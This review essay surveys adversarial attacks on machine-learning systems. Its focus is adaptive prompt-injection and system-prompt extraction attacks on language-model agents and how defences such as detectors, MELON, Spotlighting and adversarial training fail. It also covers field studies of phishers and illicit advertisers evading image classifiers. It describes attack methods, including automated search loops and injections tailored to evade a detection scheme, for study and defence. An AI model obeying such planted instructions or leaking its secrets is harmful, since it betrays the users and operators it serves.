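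Adversarial training has held up best under attack, but it offers no guarantee, and its protection is tied to the kind of change used in training. It also scales poorly to larger models, according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026). The paper's review of the field finds no current defence that satisfactorily combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness to the attacks that matter for deployed systems handling both images and text.

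## Do language-model safeguards survive attackers who adapt?

Most published safeguards for language models have failed against adaptive attacks, much as the image defences did, although at least one recent model holds out far better than its predecessors. According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), the practice of testing defences with adaptive attacks did not carry over from image models to language models. Designers usually tested a safeguard on a fixed set of attacks, or with a generic attack that was not adapted to that safeguard. The paper's researchers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, and included Carlini and Tramèr, who had broken many of the image defences.

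### Eight defences on two small agents

Prompt injection matters most for agents, which are language models that can call tools, for example to read email or make a payment. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight defences for agents on 100 cases. In each case, the attacker planted an instruction in something a tool returned, such as a product review, and succeeded if the agent carried it out.

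Three of the defences were detectors: a classifier trained to recognise injections, a language model asked to detect them with a yes or no answer, and a filter for text to which a language model assigns low probability. Four changed the agent's input by adding a warning, marking off the tool's output, repeating the user's request after that output, or rewording the output. The last defence trained the agent further on attacks it had resisted.

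Zhan and colleagues had white-box access to the agent and the defence. They added a string to the planted instruction and used gradients to choose which of its tokens (words or pieces of words) to swap, so that the harmful tool call became more likely. They swapped whole tokens because text, unlike a pixel, can't be changed by the small amounts that PGD uses. When the defence was a detector, they also tried to make it classify the text as harmless. The trained classifier had caught 61% of the original injections, but it caught only 1% of the new ones aimed at an agent built on Vicuna-7B. To beat the rewording defence, they added a second string that led the rewording model to reproduce the first.

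The adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against every defence. On the Vicuna agent, ordinary injections had worked in 56% of cases without a defence and in only 12% after the extra training. On an agent built on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, ordinary injections had worked in only 9% of cases even without a defence, but adaptive attacks also succeeded more than half the time.

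Both models are small, and their weights are public, which a gradient attack requires. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks on text unreliable. They used one against only one defence and relied mostly on attacks that don't need access to the weights.

### Twelve defences in four families

Nasr and colleagues chose twelve defences of four kinds. Three change the prompt. Spotlighting marks the trusted text, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material, and RPO adds wording that an optimiser has tuned to make the model refuse harmful requests. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are separate detectors.

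Data Sentinel and MELON rely on something the attacker is not supposed to know. Data Sentinel tells a detector model to repeat a secret key and ignore the input. If the model fails to repeat the key, Data Sentinel treats the input as hostile. MELON runs the agent twice, replacing the user's request on the second run with a request to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the tools' output probably prompted it, not the user's request.

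In every attack, the attacker repeatedly proposed a text, tried it on the defended system, scored the outcome, and used the best attempts to write the next ones. In the search version, a language model wrote the candidates and a second model graded each result from 1 to 10, with up to 800 queries for each scenario. The reinforcement-learning version also adjusted the attacking model's weights to improve its later attempts. People carried out the same loop by hand in a public contest.

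The table compares the search attack with a fixed injection template from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks for agents. The attack figures come from 80 scenarios. The last column gives the share of ordinary user tasks the agent completed. MetaSecAlign has its own row because it is a retrained version of Llama 3.3 70B rather than an addition to another model.

| Defence | Model | Fixed template succeeds | Search attack succeeds | Ordinary tasks completed |
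|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| Protect AI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| PIGuard | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| Model Armor | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| MELON | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 89% | 58% |
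| None | Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 100% | 57% |
| MetaSecAlign | Retrained Llama 3.3 70B | 5% | 96% | 73% |

MetaSecAlign's reported attack success rate on this benchmark had been 2%. PIGuard resisted attacks best, but with it the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks. MELON runs the agent a second time and depends on attackers not knowing this, yet a search that didn't use this information still succeeded 76% of the time on Llama 3.3 70B. When the attacking model was given the MELON paper and code, it wrote injections that behaved differently in the two runs, and the success rate rose to 95%.

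The defences outside the table did no better. Attacks using reinforcement learning succeeded in every test against Circuit Breakers and StruQ and in 98% of tests against RPO. Attackers got a system protected by Data Sentinel to do their task instead of the user's with over 80% accuracy, about the same as without the defence.

Automated attacks can also produce false successes. The attacker used against the StruQ defence was rewarded for making the model output a chosen phrase, and it learned to repeat a string so often that the model was likely to echo it. This earned a high score without testing the defence, so the researchers checked every successful attack by hand.

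Whether attacks almost always fail or almost always succeed depends partly on which model a defence protects. The fixed template succeeded 5% of the time against MetaSecAlign alone and 1% with Spotlighting added. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting made almost no difference even to that template. GPT-5 Mini blocked the template without any defence, but the search attack succeeded against it 75% of the time with no defence, 47% with Spotlighting and 49% with PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues judge that defences in the prompt add no robustness, which doesn't fit well with the Spotlighting figure for GPT-5 Mini. They expect that running several searches in parallel would raise that figure. They also note that results vary a lot between runs, so a single search for each scenario can't settle whether Spotlighting adds robustness.

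Model Armor is a commercial Google product, so its results are the most directly relevant to deployed systems. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it barely reduced the success of the fixed template and raised the median number of queries in successful searches only from 13 to 22. The search attack succeeded 82% of the time on both Llama 3.3 70B and MetaSecAlign, and 56% on GPT-5 Mini. These figures suggest that adding Model Armor to an agent gives little protection against an attacker who keeps trying, and it makes the agent fail at some ordinary tasks. They don't measure how well it works alongside other protections, which a customer may also run.

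### Attackers without detector scores

The search attack used each detector's confidence score as well as its verdict. The scores showed when a new wording had come closer to passing, but a product would not normally reveal them. The researchers also assumed that attackers had plenty of computing power. A company could reasonably object that its own attackers see only a refusal.

Nasr and colleagues reply that they wanted to know whether each defence works, not how many resources it takes to break. Security researchers conventionally assume that an attacker knows the design and has ample resources, so that the result reflects the defence rather than the attacker's limits. Nasr and colleagues accept that requiring more resources can be a real protection, as it is in cryptography. But breaking a good cipher takes more computation than anyone can perform, and a defence that a cluster of graphics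 processors can break within a day offers no comparable protection.

This is a fair standard for calling a defence robust. A product's operator also needs to know how much time and money an attack takes, since a safeguard may do no more than slow attackers down and raise their expenses. In the scenarios where the search attack succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, it needed a median of only 13 to 46 queries, depending on the defence.

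The contest gives better evidence about attackers who have less information. More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes in 40 challenges based on AgentDojo. The organisers hid the models' names and did not tell participants that a defence might be present. Participants still defeated every challenge, with 265 successful injections against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching and 69 against MELON.

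On the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attack attempted, people succeeded in 100% and the search in 69%. This comparison favours people, because a scenario counted as a human success if any participant solved it, while the search was run only once. Of the three participants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. So although the participants together found attacks that the search missed, the average participant was probably not a better attacker than the search.

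Participants also had advantages over many real attackers. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it worked, and they learned immediately whether they had succeeded. Someone who sends an injection to a stranger's email assistant may see none of this. Even so, in one MELON challenge with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, only 0.4% of submissions succeeded, compared with 11.1% without the defence. If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 0.4% chance would need about 170 attempts for an even chance of success. An attacker who can rehearse on their own account could easily make that many, but one who gets only three tries before an administrator notices would be unlikely to succeed.

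An attacking model trained in advance can still succeed without feedback. *CoER* (2026) describes one that could place up to three injections in each of 1,187 cases against a small model, Qwen3.5-9B. It succeeded in 38.75% of cases when it could see what the target had done, and in 29.57% when it had no feedback and no memory of its earlier attempts. It kept about three-quarters of its success rate without either, presumably because it had learned during training what tends to work.

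### Secrets in the prompt and the output filter

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) gave their attacker only a chat window. They hid three secrets, including an access token, in the system prompt (the developer's instructions, which users don't see). An attacking program tried to extract them with ten messages per round. Both the attacker and the target ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, a company that sells this kind of testing.

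The first comparison lasted 25 rounds. The undefended model leaked its entire system prompt, while most of the defences allowed only small leaks and looked fairly strong. The researchers then continued for up to 500 rounds. Screening the user's messages failed at round 39, adding security rules to the prompt failed at round 49, and marking off the user's text failed at round 84. Ranking instructions by priority lasted until round 247, and placing the rules at both ends of the prompt lasted until round 277.

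Leaks from these defences stayed small for a long time, and then a single round produced almost everything. Nasr and colleagues saw a similar jump with Data Sentinel, where their attacker did badly at first, then found a weakness and quickly refined its attack. A short test can easily end before the jump. After 250 attacks, the defence that fell at round 277 had a leak rate of 0.4% and had revealed only a small piece of its instructions.

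An output filter, used alone and as part of a combination, had no recorded leaks in 15,000 attacks. The filter is a few lines of ordinary code that block any reply containing text from the system prompt. The result is less impressive than it looks because the filter and the scoring program both searched for exact matches, so the filter blocked nearly anything the scorer could have counted as a leak. Both would have missed a secret that the model spelled out letter by letter or put into a simple code, as Deep and colleagues acknowledge.

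They also conclude that every defence relying on the model eventually broke, but their figures show an exception. When they combined all the defences except the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, and none scored above 0.10. A single secret would have scored 0.30, so on the researchers' own scale the combination leaked fragments of the instructions but no secret. Their attacker also had an unrealistic advantage, since the scoring program had access to the real secrets and its feedback showed the attacker which attempts had come closest.

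The evidence on combining defences is mixed. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) reports that one of its own detectors caught 19 of 20 attacks before they were adapted to it and none afterwards. In a related test, a stack of several detectors caught all 20 attacks, but those attacks targeted only one part of the stack. Nasr and colleagues still got past several guardrails used together.

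### Why known secrets are easier to protect

A developer can list the secrets that a system prompt contains, and a program can then compare each reply with the list. No argument from an attacker will change the result of that comparison. False alarms are also negligible, because a random code of 20 letters and digits has about 7 × 10³⁵ possible values, so a harmless reply will practically never contain the right one by accident.

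A filter can check text against a fixed list of secrets, but a detector that judges intent has no such list, and an attacker can keep rewording an instruction. An instruction to forward a report to a colleague is ordinary when it comes from the user and harmful when a stranger has planted it in a document, even if the wording is identical. The detector therefore has to work out who wrote the instruction and whether it serves the user's purpose. Nasr and colleagues found that many successful injections did not look harmful or openly try to override the user, so a detector strict enough to catch them would have a much higher false-positive rate.

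The output filter protects only what the developer can list, and only in the form listed. It cannot stop an injection that makes an agent delete a file, because no secret appears in the output. Deep and colleagues recommend a simpler solution for passwords and tokens, which is to keep them out of the prompt and have separate software perform the sensitive operation. Some system designs apply the same principle to actions by fixing the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text. Nasr and colleagues excluded these designs because the attack would fail by construction in most of their scenarios, but they note that the designs suit only some tasks.

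### What Vassilev's proof establishes

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026) presents a mathematical proof that no set of guardrails can be complete. Vassilev is a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which announced in June 2026 that the proof implies there will always be some prompt that makes an AI system disregard its rules.

The proof adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. It begins with the set of prompts that a policy forbids. This set is infinite if prompts can be of any length, because anyone can extend a forbidden prompt with harmless words. For a large number n and a forbidden prompt x, consider this statement:

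T: every program that outputs x is longer than n bits.

Fewer than 2ⁿ⁺¹ programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so T is true for all but finitely many of the forbidden prompts.

Suppose a checker could verify a proof of T for some forbidden prompt. A program could then go through all forbidden prompts and possible proofs in order of length and output the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof. It would need some fixed instructions and the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits. If n is a million and the instructions take 10,000 bits, the program is about 10,020 bits long. But it would output a prompt that, according to the verified proof, no program of a million bits or less can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify T for any forbidden prompt.

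From this, Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but that doesn't follow. The unprovable statement is about the length of programs that output a prompt, not whether the prompt is forbidden or whether a guardrail will stop it. Each step of the proof also applies to a guardrail that refuses every prompt, which no attack can get past. To show that all useful guardrails fail, the proof would need a definition of a useful guardrail, which it lacks.

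Real models limit prompt length, so the number of possible prompts is finite. Vassilev gives a second theorem for this case, built on the same statement about program length. With finitely many prompts, a complete list of the forbidden ones could exist in principle, but as Vassilev points out, there are far too many possible prompts for anyone to test them all in practice.

The proof also gives no method for finding an adversarial prompt and no estimate of how much effort the search would take. NIST takes this as a reason to keep hardening systems. Vassilev recommends constantly searching for new attacks, regularly updating the guardrails, and planning how to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. The goal is to make finding a successful attack take more resources than attackers have. The experiments support this advice independently of the theorem.

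### Gemini under Google's own attacks

Developers now publish prompt-injection figures for their own models, and the results depend heavily on the attacker. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, cite Google's October 2026 safety report for its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon. According to the report, attacks from GraySwan Arena, a public contest in hijacking agents, succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models. Contestants developed these transfer attacks on other models, so the test resembles a static attack set.

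Kurakin and his co-authors at Google DeepMind suspected that such low rates wrongly made prompt injection look solved. They built 100 scenarios in which an agent carries out a user's request while one tool returns text that the attacker controls. The attacker wins if the agent makes a particular tool call unrelated to the request, with almost exactly the right details. Sixteen attacking agents work in eight teams, share notes and scores, and together get up to 320 attempts per scenario. Gemini 4 Argon is the attacker in every row of the table, and the targets run without the safety classifiers and other defences that Google places around its models.

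| Target model | Attack success within 150 attempts | Attack success within 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 99% | 99% |

Argon is far more robust than the other six models, three of which are open-weight models from other developers. Companies can therefore make real progress by training the model itself. One method is to teach the model, after its main training, to recognise injections. Kurakin and colleagues associate this method with a 2025 report on defending Gemini. They also describe a newer method, GPT-Red, which trains an attacking model and a defending model against each other. GPT-Red is closer to adversarial training for images, where the attacks change as the model learns.

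Each new generation of models can raise the attack success rate against products that still run an older one, when attackers use the newer models. None of the three Flash models succeeded against Argon within 150 attempts, but Argon succeeded against itself in 13% of scenarios. The success rate against Gemini 3.8 Flash was 27% when it attacked itself and 66% when Argon attacked it.

Attackers also improve by keeping a record of what worked. In the main test, the agents drew on a fixed collection of earlier strategies. When Argon started with an empty collection and added to it after every success, its success rate against Gemini 3.8 Flash within 150 attempts rose from 66% to 95%. The researchers did not report the same comparison with Argon as the target, so the 34% success rate against Argon may understate what an attacker that learns could achieve.

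A company can gain some protection by hiding its model's reasoning from attackers. Gemini 3.8 Flash successfully attacked Argon in 8% of scenarios when it could read Argon's reasoning, and in none when it could not. When Gemini 3.8 Flash was the target, hiding its reasoning reduced attack success from 39% to 27%. But the main test had already hidden the targets' reasoning, and Argon as an attacker still succeeded against every target.

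These percentages do not measure how often a Google customer would come to harm. The planted instructions asked for random, mostly harmless actions, because the researchers were testing whether a model ignores instructions from a tool, not whether it recognises danger. A model that follows a harmless instruction might still refuse a harmful one. Kurakin and colleagues reply that an attacker could still cause harm through steps that each look innocent, such as listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals.

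They also tested Gemini 3.6 Flash through Google's commercial service, with the surrounding defences switched on. GLM-5.3 was the attacker, and the 80 AgentDojo scenarios had openly malicious goals. The attack succeeded in six of them, or 7.5%, within 25 attempts. An older public attack tool succeeded in two. The 7.5% rate is far below the 99% in the table, but the difference can't all be attributed to the surrounding defences, because the attacker, the goals and the number of attempts also changed.

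Tests of this kind leave out the software through which people use a model. In March 2026, according to Deep and colleagues, a security researcher reported a flaw in Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome. Visiting a malicious web page was enough to let an attacker inject instructions and extract the user's data. Deep and colleagues class this as a problem that requires changes to a product's architecture, since no wording in the prompt would fix it.

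## What do real attackers do?

In the cases researchers have examined, attackers mostly used simple, visible tricks, such as blurring a logo or adding noise to a photograph. None of these cases shows that an attacker computed a gradient. But the evidence is limited, and most of it comes from attacks that a detector flagged or a researcher happened to notice.

Public records contain very little evidence of adversarial attacks. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched the AI Incident Database, which holds more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. They found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". In 2020, the research firm Gartner predicted that by 2022, 30% of cyberattacks would use adversarial examples, stolen models or tampered training data. The database can't show whether that forecast was wrong, because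 it contains only failures that someone recognised and reported.

### Phishing pages that confused a detector

The researchers then studied the logs of a cybersecurity company that sells a detector for phishing pages, which imitate a real website to steal passwords. Several image classifiers examine a screenshot of each page. One identifies the logo, for example, and another looks for forms that ask for input. Together they produce a confidence score. The system automatically blocks or allows the clear cases and sends the uncertain ones to human analysts.

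In July 2022, the phishing detector processed hundreds of thousands of pages and marked 9,174 as uncertain. Two of the researchers searched the screenshots for possible adversarial examples, considering only the 40 sites that phishers imitated most. They stopped after finding 100 in about 4,600 pages. The others were unlike the detector's training data, for instance because a company had changed its logo. About 2% of the pages they reviewed looked like deliberate evasion. If the unreviewed pages were similar, the full set contained about 200 such pages.

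| Tactic | Pages using it, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Changing the style of the company name | 25 |
| Blurring the logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| Leaving out the company name | 16 |
| Leaving out the logo | 13 |
| Using a different logo | 12 |
| Stretching the logo | 11 |
| Repeating forms or images | 10 |
| Adding a background pattern | 8 |
| Disguising login words (such as "Passwrd") | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

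The counts add up to 147 because some pages combined several tactics. Six pages had neither a logo nor a company name. Many of the tactics stop software from reading the company's name in the image, while a hurried person still recognises the brand. Such tactics require no access to the detector, and phishers had used them for decades.

The reviewers judged the pages by eye, and a careless phisher may crop a logo by accident. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove how anyone made a particular page without asking the attacker. They still think it reasonable to conclude that phishers would choose these methods over ones that require more resources.

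A more serious problem is that the sample would miss the most successful attacks. Analysts receive a page only when the detector is unsure about it, so they never see a page that fools the detector completely. An optimised attack is likely to do this, because it can keep lowering the detector's score until the page looks clearly harmless. The logs are good evidence that simple tricks are common and sometimes confuse a commercial product, but they are almost no evidence of how many phishers use optimised attacks. To find those attacks, the company would have to check a random sample of the pages it had allowed, or trace pages that victims reported later.

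### Altered images in illicit advertising

Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Stealthy Porn*, searched instead for images that had got past a detector. They collected just over four million images from two Chinese platforms, the forum Baidu Tieba and the microblogging site Sina Weibo. Both ban pornography, but advertisers of sex apps, gambling sites and similar businesses post it there with a link, a messaging ID or a QR code.

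These advertisers can't hide everything in a picture, because customers need to see enough to be interested and to find the contact details. Yuan's team built a search tool that relies on this limit. It kept images that contained text or a QR code, located the people in them, and checked each person separately for explicit content. It then ran detectors from Google, Baidu, Yahoo and Clarifai, and reported an image only if at least one of them missed it. The search found more than 4,000 altered images, about one in a thousand of those collected.

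The advertisers had visibly altered the pictures by adding noise or texture, blurring them, or converting them to greyscale, which removes the skin colours that many detectors look for. Of the images found, 35.6% got past all four detectors. The search left out every image that all four detectors had caught, so this figure isn't the advertisers' success rate.

Some tricks took more thought. One image showed different content on a white background and on a black one, so what people saw depended on their browser. Some advertisers used QR codes with unusual shapes that three common scanning programs could not detect, but that WeChat, the messaging app their customers were likely to use, always could. These advertisers had apparently found a difference between the platform's software and the customer's, which is more useful to them than an invisible change to the pixels. Attackers also worked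 at scale, with one campaign using 1,325 altered images. Of the accounts that spread such images, 1,676 had been hijacked from legitimate users.

### Five kinds of attacker freedom

Neither the phishers nor the advertisers tried to keep their changes small. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) had already argued that real attackers rarely need to. It divided attackers into five groups by what they are free to submit.

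| What the attacker submits | What limits the attacker | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | Cannot choose the original input, and nobody may be able to see the change | None found |
| Content-preserving change | Cannot choose the original input, and its content must survive | A pirated boxing match that has to get past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | The input must seem genuine to a person | A disguise that gets a banned visitor past a face-recognition camera and a guard |
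| Content-constrained input | The input must carry a certain kind of content | Spam that still advertises something |
| Unconstrained input | No limit on the input | An attempt to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

The usual image benchmarks come closest to the first row. Gilmer's team looked for a real product whose attackers would have to make indistinguishable changes, and found none. Subtle changes often help an attacker, for example by delaying discovery, but an attacker who can't make them will usually try something cruder. People who watch a pirated boxing match want the attacker to succeed and don't mind a cropped picture or a wide border.

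The phishing pages and the illicit advertisements fit the fourth row. A phishing page has to persuade a victim to type in a password, and an advertisement has to keep its contact details. Neither has to resemble an original pixel by pixel, so there is nothing to measure ε from.

Attackers can also ignore the model. Research papers often use the example of a stop sign altered so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that knocking the sign over or putting a bag over it is much easier and works in any light and from any angle. Wind also knocks signs over, so the car already has to cope with missing signs.

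In what Gilmer's team calls the test set attack, the attacker submits unaltered inputs until the model gets one wrong. Robust models can be more vulnerable to this than ordinary ones. An attacker using CIFAR-10 test images can expect an error after about 16 tries with the top RobustBench model, compared with 200 for the best undefended one. The attack is useful only to someone who can choose the input freely and benefits from any mistake, but robustness papers seldom specify whether their assumed attackers fit this description.

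### What researchers study and what outsiders can reach

To compare research with practice, Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed the 1,549 papers that the four leading computer-security conferences published from 2019 to 2021. They found 88 about attacks on machine learning or defences against such attacks. Of the 88, 63% ran tests on images, while only 5% considered malware, phishing or network intrusion, where criminals already make money. Only 20% experimented on a real machine-learning system, and 89% studied only neural networks, although many companies use simpler models.

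More than a quarter of the papers didn't mention costs. In a 2023 talk, Apruzzese and colleagues added that only three papers gave a figure in dollars and that none of the measurements included human effort. They object to the large gaps that the papers leave when taken together, but they don't regard any single paper as wrong for this reason.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who worked on AI in industry about what outsiders could access in their systems. Only 4.1% described a system in which an outsider could both inspect the model and submit inputs, as a white-box attack requires. Another 34.6% described a system open to a black-box attack. A quarter said outsiders had no access at all, including to the training data and the model's outputs.

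The 4.1% figure may underestimate how many systems face a well-informed attacker. Nearly half of the participants said they further trained a third-party model on their own data. If the original model is public, an attacker can use it to prepare a transfer attack on the company's version.

The survey also asked how many queries an outsider could make:

| Queries allowed | Share of participants |
|---|---|
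| None | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | 15.6% |
| No answer | 19.1% |

Grosse and colleagues compared these answers with eleven black-box attacks from the literature. Eight of the attacks needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but few companies set a limit in that range. They conclude that researchers are too generous to the attacker. The mismatch is smaller than it looks, because an attack that needs 500 queries also works within any higher limit. About 24% of participants allowed more than 1,000 queries, so their query limits would not stop most of the eleven attacks. Attacks that need fewer queries would make the most difference to the 15.5% of participants who allowed some queries but fewer than 100.

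These answers are self-reported, and a company's systems may give access that its staff don't know about. The participants came mostly from Europe and North America, and about a quarter of them left part of the questionnaire blank. Participants' knowledge of AI security was not significantly related to how much access their systems gave. Grosse's team suggests that the business model or the type of application may matter more.

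Practitioners also seem to feel little urgency. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, most participants in a 2020 survey of 28 companies did not know how to respond to questions about attacks on machine learning. In a survey published in 2022, practitioners generally responded "Why do so?" when asked about countermeasures.

### What a query count leaves out

Researchers usually measure the effort of a black-box attack in queries. A 2021 phishing contest, whose organisers shared their data with Apruzzese's team, shows why this can mislead. Contestants received the code of ten phishing pages and had to alter each page without changing how it looked in a browser. Seven detectors then gave each page a probability of being phishing, and a probability below 0.1 counted as an evasion. The organisers ranked teams by how many evasions they achieved and how few queries they made. Four teams achieved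 all 70 possible evasions within the 42 days allowed.

| Place | Queries | First and last submission | What is known of the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 320 | Day 31 to day 42 | Two researchers from the security company Kaspersky |
| 2nd | 343 | Day 31 to day 41 | Relied on knowledge of web pages |
| 3rd | 608 | Day 5 to day 12 | One person |
| 4th | 9,982 | Day 17 to day 42 | Probably used automation |

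Checking ten pages once against seven detectors takes 70 queries. The winners used the fewest queries, enough for less than five such rounds, while the fourth team used enough for more than 140. The two winners made 288 fewer queries than the third-placed contestant, but they finished later. They submitted their last pages on day 42, while the third-placed contestant, working alone, finished on day 12. If all three people had worked every day until they finished, the winners would have spent 84 person-days on the attack and the third-placed contestant 12.

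Nobody recorded hours, so the true difference in labour is unknown. The winners later suggested that they started after noticing a leading score of 343 queries, which appeared only on day 41. Apruzzese and colleagues find this hard to believe, because the winners made their first submission on day 31 and submitted nine successful pages within hours of the new score.

The winners' account explains how the rules shaped their attack. They considered training a copy of the detectors and attacking that, which takes many queries but probably less human work, and gave up the idea because they would have lost the contest. A phisher who can query a detector freely has no reason to save queries, and may prefer the fourth team's approach, which used 31 times as many queries as the winners' but probably little human effort. Query counts matter against a service that cuts people off after a few dozen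 attempts. Against a service with no limit, the attacker mainly spends skilled time, which papers rarely report.

### When an optimised attack pays

Suppose a phisher can choose between two ways of getting pages past a detector (the figures are invented). A simple trick costs $1 a page and works 30% of the time. An optimised attack costs $500 to develop and nothing per page after that, and it works 90% of the time. Each page that gets through earns $50. For n pages, the expected profits are:

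Simple trick: n × (0.3 × $50 − $1) = $14n

Optimised attack: n × (0.9 × $50) − $500 = $45n − $500

The optimised attack earns $31 more per page than blurring the logo, so it makes up its cost on the 17th page. With 16 pages, the phisher would make $220 from the optimised attack and $224 from blurring the logo. With 17, the figures are $265 and $238, and with 1,000 they are $44,500 and $14,000. The optimised attack is therefore worth buying for a gang that runs thousands of pages, but not for a person who runs one small scam.

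This comparison assumes that both attackers post the same number of pages. If pages are cheap and each can reach new victims, a phisher can make up for a low success rate by posting more pages. Three simple pages earn $42 on average, almost as much as one optimised page. The optimised attack becomes more profitable than posting three times as many simple pages only from its 167th page. Few people buy fake sunglasses from a single spam post, so Apruzzese and colleagues expect most spammers to post in bulk and very few to put much effort into imitating ordinary users.

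An optimised attack also has to keep working long enough to repay its cost. In July 2022 Joshua Saxe, chief scientist of the AI team at the security company Sophos, wrote on Twitter that adversarial examples were not a first-priority concern for his team. Konstantin Berlin, who headed the team, added that the optimisation was cheap compared with building a tool whose output varied enough to have no recognisable signature. He bet that if someone used most of the published attacks at scale, Sophos would block them within hours and the attacker would have to rewrite the tool. In the example above, if the defender blocks the optimised attack after ten pages, the phisher has spent $500 to earn $450, whereas the simple trick would have made a profit of $140.

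Automation helps attackers by reducing development costs. If the optimised attack costs $50 to develop instead of $500, it pays off from the second page, and at $4 it pays off from the first. The language-model agents in the *AutoAdvExBench* tests cost less than $4 per attempt, although most of their attempts on real defences failed.

For prompt injection, Nasr and colleagues' automated search beat a fixed template by a wide margin, so an attacker who can easily run such a search has little reason to keep using the template. The field studies of phishing pages and illicit advertisements date from 2022 and 2019, before many people used AI agents that read web pages and act on them, so they can't show how often attackers now plant instructions for such agents or how carefully they write them.

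Defenders weigh costs too, and the company that builds a detector may not be the one that pays when it fails. Apruzzese and colleagues describe an attacker who gets ransomware past a detector and demands a ransom from the customer who bought the detector. The vendor's contract usually protects it from liability, and if not, it probably has insurance. The vendor therefore has little financial reason to pay for a more robust model unless failures drive customers away.

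### The worst case or the attackers in the logs?

Practitioners who favour testing against observed attackers argue mainly that resources are limited. When Battista Biggio, a prominent researcher in the field, told the Sophos team that optimised attacks could reveal blind spots even in complex systems, Berlin asked why those attacks should take priority when many of the more common ones already got through. If a team spends a year defending against a rare attack, the common ones keep working during that year. If the defence also makes the system err more often on ordinary inputs, attackers who simply try inputs until one works will succeed more often.

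Gilmer and colleagues describe a defence based on observed attacks. Spammers were deliberately misspelling words that filters associated with spam, and Sculley, Wachman and Brodley designed a filter to withstand those misspellings. The filter could still fail in the worst case, but it addressed what spammers were doing at the time. This approach suits spam because each missed message does little damage and the defender can update the filter when spammers change tactics.

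The best argument for worst-case testing is that attackers adapt to the defence. Phishers have no reason to compute gradients while blurring a logo works. Sophisticated attacks may therefore be rare in the logs only because simple ones still succeed, and they could become more common soon after a company blocks the simple ones.

Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the 2018 paper, disagreed with his co-authors' view that a model with more errors across the space of possible inputs should be easier to attack. He argued that in security the number of errors usually matters less than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. His own one-step attack, the one behind the panda picture, leads to a vanishingly small part of that space, but most undefended models fail there and an attacker can calculate exactly where it is. He wanted researchers to test under conditions close to actual use, in which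 attackers are present some of the time, rather than only under attack.

The two sides in the Twitter exchange were partly talking about different attackers. Berlin meant attacks large enough for a security company to notice, while many papers assume an attacker who goes unnoticed. Biggio also said his group had never claimed to bypass a complete antivirus product. They had wanted to show that some ways of building a detector were much less secure than others.

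An anonymous reviewer of the paper by Apruzzese and colleagues argued that a defence can reasonably assume an attacker can only send queries, because a company can enforce that limit. The reviewer thought it unreasonable to count on the attacker not knowing how the defence works, because that knowledge can leak and the company can't take it back. Apruzzese's team accepted the distinction but still thought it unfair for reviewers to reject a defence merely because it assumes a less informed attacker, if such attackers are the likely ones.

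Much of the dispute comes from using "worst case" for tests that cover only a narrow set of changes. Mądry and colleagues tested their model for handwritten digits against an attacker with complete knowledge of it, but allowed only changes within an L-infinity budget. In 2018 nobody had broken the model within that budget. Gilmer and colleagues ignored the budget and drew a line at a random angle across each digit, which left the digit readable. They needed a median of six queries to find an error, with no access to the model's weights or training data.

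An evaluation can limit itself to what real attackers can do and still look for the worst case within those limits. For a phishing detector, this means allowing any page that a browser displays and a victim would believe, allowing as many attempts as the service permits, and having someone who knows the detector try to beat it. This search matters more when a single successful attack can do more damage. Operators of a spam filter can usually adapt after a new trick appears, but at a secure site, the first person to get past a face-recognition gate may do all the harm.

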